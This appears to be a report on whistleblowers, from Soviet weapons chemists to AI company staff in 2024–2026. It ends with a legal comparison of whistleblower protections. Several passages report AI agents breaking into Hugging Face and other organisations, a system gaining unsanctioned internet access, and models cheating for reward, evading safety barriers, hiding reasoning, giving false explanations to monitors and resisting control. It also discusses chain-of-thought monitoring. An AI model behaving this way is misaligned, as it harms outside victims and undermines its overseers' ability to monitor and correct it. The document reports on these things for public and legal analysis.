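Vil Mirzayanov counts as a whistleblower who stayed in the country. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, and part of his job was to make sure no traces escaped that foreign spies could detect. He first wrote about the work in a Moscow newspaper in 1991 and lost his job. In September 1992 he and Lev Fyodorov, another chemist, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new and more powerful nerve agent while Moscow was negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons.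 This type of agent is now known as Novichok.

Security officers arrested him that October and charged him with revealing state secrets. He refused to take part in a closed trial, and the authorities jailed him again in early 1994. After protests by scientists and politicians abroad, prosecutors dropped the case that March. He later moved to the United States. He had avoided publishing chemical formulas in 1992, which helped his defence but left outsiders with little to test. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and never declared the new agents. The treaty's members added them to its list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England.

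Mirzayanov's case shows that the disclosure rate, λ, can change over time. No insider is known to have exposed Biopreparat between 1973 and the autumn of 1989, when Pasechnik defected. Two more insiders defected within about three years. With 32,000 staff, that is about 2 disclosures per 100,000 people a year, ten times the rate for the earlier period. With so few events, chance could account for some of the increase, but circumstances had also changed. Soviet citizens could travel more easily, newspapers would print things that censors had once removed, and by 1992 the state that had demanded insiders' silence no longer existed.

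## AI company employees who spoke out, 2024–2026

Employees of American AI companies can leave when they like, and reporters want to hear from them. Since 2024, well over a thousand have signed public warnings about their industry, though very few have disclosed anything confidential. They have mainly risked their jobs and money, whereas Biopreparat's scientists could not resign safely, and for most of the programme's life no Soviet newspaper would have printed their story.

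### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed, so they could not explain their silence.

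Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that he risked losing about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the Vox report, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. The company then told former staff that it would not take back vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused.

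Outsiders could check one of his claims, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India in 2022 without a safety board's approval. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied this and then reversed itself. His more general complaints were harder to check. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it published.

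OpenAI also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The company accused them of leaking information, but it was not clear what information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo about how poorly OpenAI protected its secrets from foreign spies, and had given it to the board after a security incident. In his account, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him an official warning for this. He later said the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. A spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. OpenAI had a very similar dispute with three other researchers in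 2026.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

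The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support open debate, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request was the most ambitious, because in practice the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

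Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group called the company reckless but offered few details. The criticism was fair, but the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, and they were asking for permission to share them. As a result, readers had almost nothing to assess except the signatories' reputations.

A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had better evidence behind it. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had told the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements were illegal. They said the agreements made employees give up government whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. The alleged offence was in the agreements themselves, so the SEC could judge the complaint by reading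 them, without having to trust the whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask about the company's safety commitments. The senators were partly responding to a *Washington Post* report that employees thought OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model.

### How the incidents of 2026 came out

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Neither side has published evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is true. In the week the news broke, an OpenAI researcher who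 had quit said in the *New York Times* that she feared the company's advertising plans could lead it to manipulate users.

These disputes were about products. From July the argument was about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, getting into computers outside the companies that ran them. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | When the company knew |
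|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests, from April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki | Outside researchers found it and Reuters reported it on 4 September | By June, according to the researchers |
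| OpenAI agents reached an Australian Medicare website | The *New York Times* reported it on 23 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | Unclear |
| An OpenAI system got limited internet access during training | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | 20 September |

The companies thus announced about half of these incidents themselves. Critics have treated the Hugging Face case as one where the victim forced OpenAI to disclose. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah pointed out in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That is correct, but if OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, it first failed to notice its role rather than hiding it.

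The German case is worse for OpenAI. In a letter to the company on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited outside researchers' finding that it seemed to know by June and had taken steps to cut off its agents' access, and the senator asked why it had told nobody. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of colleagues in Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents. Both companies replied, but on 2 September Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the replies inadequate. His main complaint to OpenAI was that it had not released the logs of what its agents did.

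No employee is publicly known to have revealed any of the six incidents, although journalists do not name all their sources. Insiders mainly revealed what managers had been told beforehand. The *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper, the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar and 19 other House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Altman on 29 October, and added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to Congress.

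A test that OpenAI ran gives some support to the two employees' warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI said its new monitoring software flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the July records. However, software built after an attack may be unusually good at spotting that attack.

### The letter on pacing and a resignation

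In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike the 2024 letter, it had managers among its signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one if necessary.

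Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading companies. About 28 per cent of the signatories (394) worked at OpenAI. The letter disclosed no secrets, and signing it probably carried no risk for most people, since their bosses had signed it or praised the idea. The letter is therefore good evidence of what staff believed, but not of how many would take a risk for those beliefs.

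In late August METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, published an investigation reporting that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He spoke under his own name but released no internal documents, offering only his own judgement and his colleagues' opinions.

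### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had argued for keeping AI systems easy to monitor. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and reading this is one of the few ways to see why the model did something. In a 2025 paper, the three researchers and co-authors from the main AI companies called the opportunity to monitor models this way "fragile". Balesni worried that companies would build models "much better at thinking inside their heads".

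The most detailed account of the dismissals is the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets.

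Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and made Korbak its technical contact. The company wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, but Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs while he was also campaigning on the design of OpenAI's models. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

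On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. About a week later the company called the three into separate meetings at 2 pm and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

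OpenAI at first said only that unnamed staff had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The Fortune report, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), also includes the researchers' accounts of what managers told them. Korbak said they told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalled a complaint that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email.

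On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source for *The Information* and said the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They wrote that the rules for working with METR were still being made up during the investigation, and that Korbak had followed them as they stood. According to the letter, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and technical staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which nobody at the company had raised with them.

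The letter ended with three requests that OpenAI would find hard to refuse: to keep its promise to bring in external evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about evaluators and monitoring, but that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach. A spokeswoman later told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email, which makes it less clear what Wang did wrong.

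It is impossible to tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI questioned other employees too, and no other dismissals are known, so it presumably thought it had specific grounds for dismissing these three. It had also tolerated their criticism for some time. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reprints a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But in the weeks since the dismissals, OpenAI has not named a single document or secret that the three mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. The company may have legal reasons for saying little.

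Deleting the messages hurt both sides. The messages would have helped to clear Korbak if he and Greenblatt discussed only the investigation, and would have helped OpenAI if they discussed the design of Astra. Korbak says, correctly, that self-deleting messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, but an employee who deals with an external evaluator on a sensitive matter is better off with a record.

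The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential and spoke to outsiders only as part of their jobs. By that account, they lost their jobs for doing their work and became whistleblowers only when they published their letter. If OpenAI's suspicions were right, at least one of them was a source for the press or for someone who talked to the press. The difference matters because employees who stick to approved channels expect to be safer than those who leak.

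### What has happened since

Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the dismissals very likely made people more careful. Staff did not know exactly what the three had done, so they could not be sure of avoiding it.

In their October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, covering what the three had shared and with whom, and asked for answers by 13 November. They also urged OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. OpenAI later said the pause had run only from 20 September to 1 October, ending four weeks before the letter.

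Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give external evaluators access like that of employees. On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. The dismissals came two days later. Anthropic carried out its pledge in October by giving METR staff office space and access to its internal systems. But it told employees not to share some categories of information with METR, including the design of its models, which it thought too likely to leak.

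OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo, which Balesni helped to found, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. Former OpenAI safety researchers objected to the terms more strongly.

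Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything that OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a casual remark may be wrong and Apollo has a duty to check it. But it means a worried engineer cannot rely on an evaluator to publish a warning that only the company could confirm.

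### The unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models to the public. More than two dozen sources who knew of internal debates at the two companies told Axios that both had models far more capable than the ones they were selling. Some thought the problems were fixable, some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

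The sources gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests, more capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward, even when that meant getting round safety barriers. Second, the most advanced models were showing less of their reasoning, and sometimes gave false explanations that would satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that, in some tests, people had found the systems difficult or at times impossible to control. Korbak and Balesni had been warning about this danger before they lost their jobs.

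The companies did not deny the report outright. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and would require stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

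Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, and American intelligence would have done much better with two dozen real witnesses to Iraq's mobile laboratories. But these sources work in the same few buildings and talk to each other, so they may be repeating the same rumours and test results. Axios has published no documents from them. The statements that outsiders could check were mostly about what the models can do. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Mathematicians can check a proof, but outsiders would need access to a model to check a claim that it deceives its monitors.

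The sources appear to have suffered no consequences so far for speaking anonymously. But anonymity limited what they could achieve, because Congress cannot question an unnamed witness. Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

### Employees acting together

The employees' strongest precedent for collective action came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board took him back within days. The protest had nothing to do with safety warnings, but the three researchers repeated its slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," at the end of their letter.

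Safety campaigns inside the companies have asked for much less. The signatories of the July letter addressed the government and did not threaten to stop work. Balesni had been trying to get rival companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor, which depended on employees talking to people at other companies and to outside researchers. His dismissal made those conversations look dangerous. Koch and Scorah work with outside organisations that help AI whistleblowers speak out.

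Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff works remarkably well for the effort involved. Many people in the companies want to do the right thing, he wrote, and managers fear they will find it harder to hire and keep talent if employees see them as the villains. The collapse of the exit agreements supports him, since OpenAI gave way within days of the first report. The October dismissals count against him, because nobody got their job back. The difference may be partly that the exit agreements threatened every employee's equity, while the dismissals directly affected only three people, whom the company had accused of misconduct. Staff who want to help the next person dismissed this way would need to agree on a response before they know the facts of the case.

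## What the law protects in late 2026: the case of a hidden AI research speed-up

After the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, employees of AI companies had to guess what they could safely say and to whom. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the federal laws for private companies generally protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. For other reports, an employee depends on state law, or on another country's law if she works abroad.

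An invented case makes these laws easier to compare. An engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that a large AI company's researchers use to run experiments. Internal measurements show that AI has more than doubled the pace of the company's research, but the safety report published with its newest model puts this AI research speed-up well below a factor of two. No model has hurt anyone or escaped. The engineer wants to report the discrepancy because a company that does two years of research in one could reach dangerous capabilities before regulators, or its own safety staff, are ready for them.

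She might be mistaken. "Research pace" has no agreed definition, so the report may describe how quickly the company's models improve, while the measurements she saw may count how much code its researchers finish. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who make honest mistakes, as long as their belief was reasonable, but the laws differ on what that belief has to be about.

### California

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The engineer's employer exceeds both thresholds.

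SB 53's own whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but not an engineer who keeps experiments running. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

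If she does qualify, she may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Faster research is not on that list. She could argue that it makes an escape more likely, but she knows only about a rate of progress and could not point to an incident of that size.

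She may also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, where her case is stronger. The law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A statement about research pace probably counts only if it is part of a risk assessment. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and some frameworks cover the automation of AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set its highest level for self-improvement at a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

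Much therefore depends on the threshold her company chose. If it promised extra precautions at a speed-up of two, the false sentence hides that it has crossed that threshold. If the threshold is five, the company can argue that the difference between 1.5 and 2.2 is immaterial. It can also defend any statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time, and the lack of an agreed definition would help it do so.

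Whether she is a covered employee matters much less if she reports a violation of law. California's general whistleblower rule, summarised in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation, and SB 53 leaves that rule in place. Winshell's word "illusion" is therefore too strong for reports of violations, but it is fair for reports of danger, because neither rule protects an ordinary engineer who makes one.

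A covered employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The general rule is similar and also covers reports to other government agencies. Neither rule protects her if she goes to a journalist or to a private evaluator such as METR.

SB 53 also comes close to requiring companies to report a speed-up. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that never assesses its research speed-up as a catastrophic risk has nothing to summarise. If research moved at double the usual pace, each quarterly summary would cover six months of progress at the old rate.

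The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Attorney General's first annual report on what covered employees have disclosed is due on 1 January 2027, so the public does not yet know whether anyone has used the law.

### New York and Illinois

If the engineer worked in the company's New York office, she could be protected without finding a violation. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the state widened in 2022, also protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She may tell a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before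 going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

Most states protect only reports of violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but Illinois is one too. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has also covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety.

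Whether a research speed-up is such a danger is an open question. The phrase comes from the law on federal employees, where courts have interpreted it most fully. Teresa Chambers lost her job as head of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer's case would be strong on seriousness. The speed-up brings any harm closer, but she could not give a date. Her case would be weakest on likelihood, because her evidence would consist largely of forecasts on which experts disagree. It would be much stronger if she could also show that the company's safety tests were falling behind its research, since that is a specific failure that someone could check.

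New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will penalise large developers for false statements. A New York engineer should then be able to argue that there was a violation as well as a danger. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI.

### The European Union and Britain

An engineer in the company's Paris or Dublin office would come under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, as written into French or Irish law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees.

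The directive's definition of a breach is wider than California's. It includes acts that defeat the object or purpose of the rules, even if they are not strictly unlawful. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble mentions models that train other models as a possible source of such risk. An engineer could reasonably argue that a company defeats the purpose of that duty by publishing a false figure for its research speed-up. Her case would be stronger if the company had also given the figure to the European Commission, which can fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

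The preamble to the AI Act exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Nobody has yet tested in court how this applies to a model that a company uses only to speed up its research.

The engineer may report inside the company, to a national authority or to the Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials send follow-up questions without learning who the sender is. She may also go to the press if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The directive shields her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably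 believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Her colleague in San Francisco could use the same tool, but a European court probably could not protect that colleague's job.

In London she would rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. Deliberate concealment is also on the list, but only when the hidden information itself tends to show one of the other wrongs, so hiding a speed-up counts only if the speed-up endangers someone or breaks a rule. A future danger must also be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal took that word to mean probable, though it was discussing future breaches of legal obligations.

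British law can protect workers who report to their employer, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit. The list includes no regulator for frontier AI. The law can also protect workers who go to a newspaper, but under stricter conditions, including that they do not act for personal gain.

### Securities law, before and after a listing

The American ban on fraud in buying and selling shares covers the shares of private companies. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law, also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

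The engineer's difficulty is that her company has hidden something investors would probably see as good news, while the SEC's AI cases have tended to involve overstated claims. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites the SEC's charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI.

But hiding good news can also be fraud. In April 1964 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, issued a press release playing down rumours of a large ore discovery in Ontario. Four days later it announced a major discovery. People who sold their shares in between missed the rise in price. A federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that a misleading press release could violate the fraud rule if it was likely to influence investors, even if the company itself was not trading its shares. In the engineer's case, the equivalent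 sellers would be employees who sold shares in a company-organised sale after the false report came out. She would have to show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the speed-up. That seems likely, since much of an AI company's value depends on how good its future models will be.

To get protection under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, she would have to report to the SEC, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that an employee who complains only to managers is not a whistleblower under that Act. If her information led to penalties of more than $1 million, she could also receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money.

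Her position would improve if the company listed its shares. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that employees of publicly traded companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The Act covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. A listed company must also publish annual and quarterly reports certified by its chief executive and finance chief, and the false sentence would be much easier to attack if it appeared in one of those. Buyers of the shares could also sue over a false statement in the offering document without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

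Listing on a stock exchange does not specifically require a company to publish its research speed-up. It could tell investors that AI tools have "significantly accelerated" its work without giving a number. Securities law protects people who trade shares, so a danger to everyone else matters under it only if it also affects the share price.

### What she must prove, and what she could win

These laws differ more in what they cover than in their remedies. The last row gives the terms of the federal AI whistleblower bill, which Congress has not passed.

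| Law | What she must show | What the company must then show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, both rules | Her report contributed to the punishment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Damages, legal fees, a court order while the case runs |
| New York, section 740 | The company punished her because of her report | It had other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
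| EU directive | She reported and then suffered harm | Justified grounds for its action | Full compensation, interim relief under national law |
| Britain | She made a protected disclosure and suffered for it | Its reason for acting | Compensation without a cap; interim relief if she applies within seven days of dismissal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Her report contributed to the punishment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, damages |
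| Dodd-Frank | She had reported to the SEC in writing, and the company punished her for it | No special burden | Reinstatement, double lost pay, legal fees |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Her report contributed to the punishment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages, legal fees |

The burden of proof matters because an employer can nearly always find some rule that a dismissed employee broke, such as a ban on unapproved messaging apps. Under the "contributed to" standard, she does not have to show that her report was the main reason for her dismissal. The company has to prove that it would have dismissed her for the other conduct alone. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about a UBS analyst, that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

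Winning may still come too late to help the public. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee complains first to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. By then, the engineer's former employer, doing research at double speed, would have done about a year's work at the old pace. Court orders under California's SB 53 are faster, and a judge deciding whether to grant one must consider the chilling effect of the punishment on other covered employees.

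### The companies' own policies

A company can promise its employees more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. The policy invites staff to report suspected breaches of the law or company policy, offers an anonymous hotline, and recognises their right to go to government agencies.

In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety thresholds, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy itself. It also promised them protection from retaliation and a way to reach the board if the report concerned the official in charge. The company said it would not use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. A policy that covers such breaches would suit the engineer better than one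 limited to illegal conduct, because a false assessment of the speed-up could breach the company's policy without breaking any law.

Alphabet and Meta, as listed companies, have general codes of conduct, and their audit committees must provide a confidential channel for accounting complaints. An engineer worried about the pace of research would have to fit her concern into channels designed mostly for other problems.

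SB 53 now requires all the large developers, at a minimum, to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell anyone who uses it, every month, what the company has done about the report. Companies must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, though a report that accuses an officer or director need not go to that person.

These promises are useful while a company wants to keep them, but it can usually rewrite a policy when it likes, and an employee may find the policy hard to enforce in court. A safe reporting channel also does little for someone whose complaint is that the company's leaders approved the false sentence.

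### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would be the first federal law written for whistleblowers in the AI industry. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, so the engineer would not have to show that safety was part of her work.

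The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security weaknesses that could let a thief or foreign government acquire advanced AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, considers the protection for reports of danger the most important part because it fills a significant gap in existing law. Sayidali and colleagues add that this standard is considerably broader than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

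The bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, not reports of danger in general. The engineer would still have to say what an appropriate response to the speed-up would have been, such as warning the government or tightening safety tests, and that her company had not made it. The false report would be good evidence that it had not. The inclusion of national security would help her, because a sudden lead in AI research is at least as easy to present as a security matter as a health risk.

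She could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, or someone in authority at her company, but not the press. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. It also wants courts to be able to act as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and it wants a ban, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on agreements that discourage reporting. The bill already prevents contracts, including compulsory arbitration agreements, from waiving an employee's rights under it.

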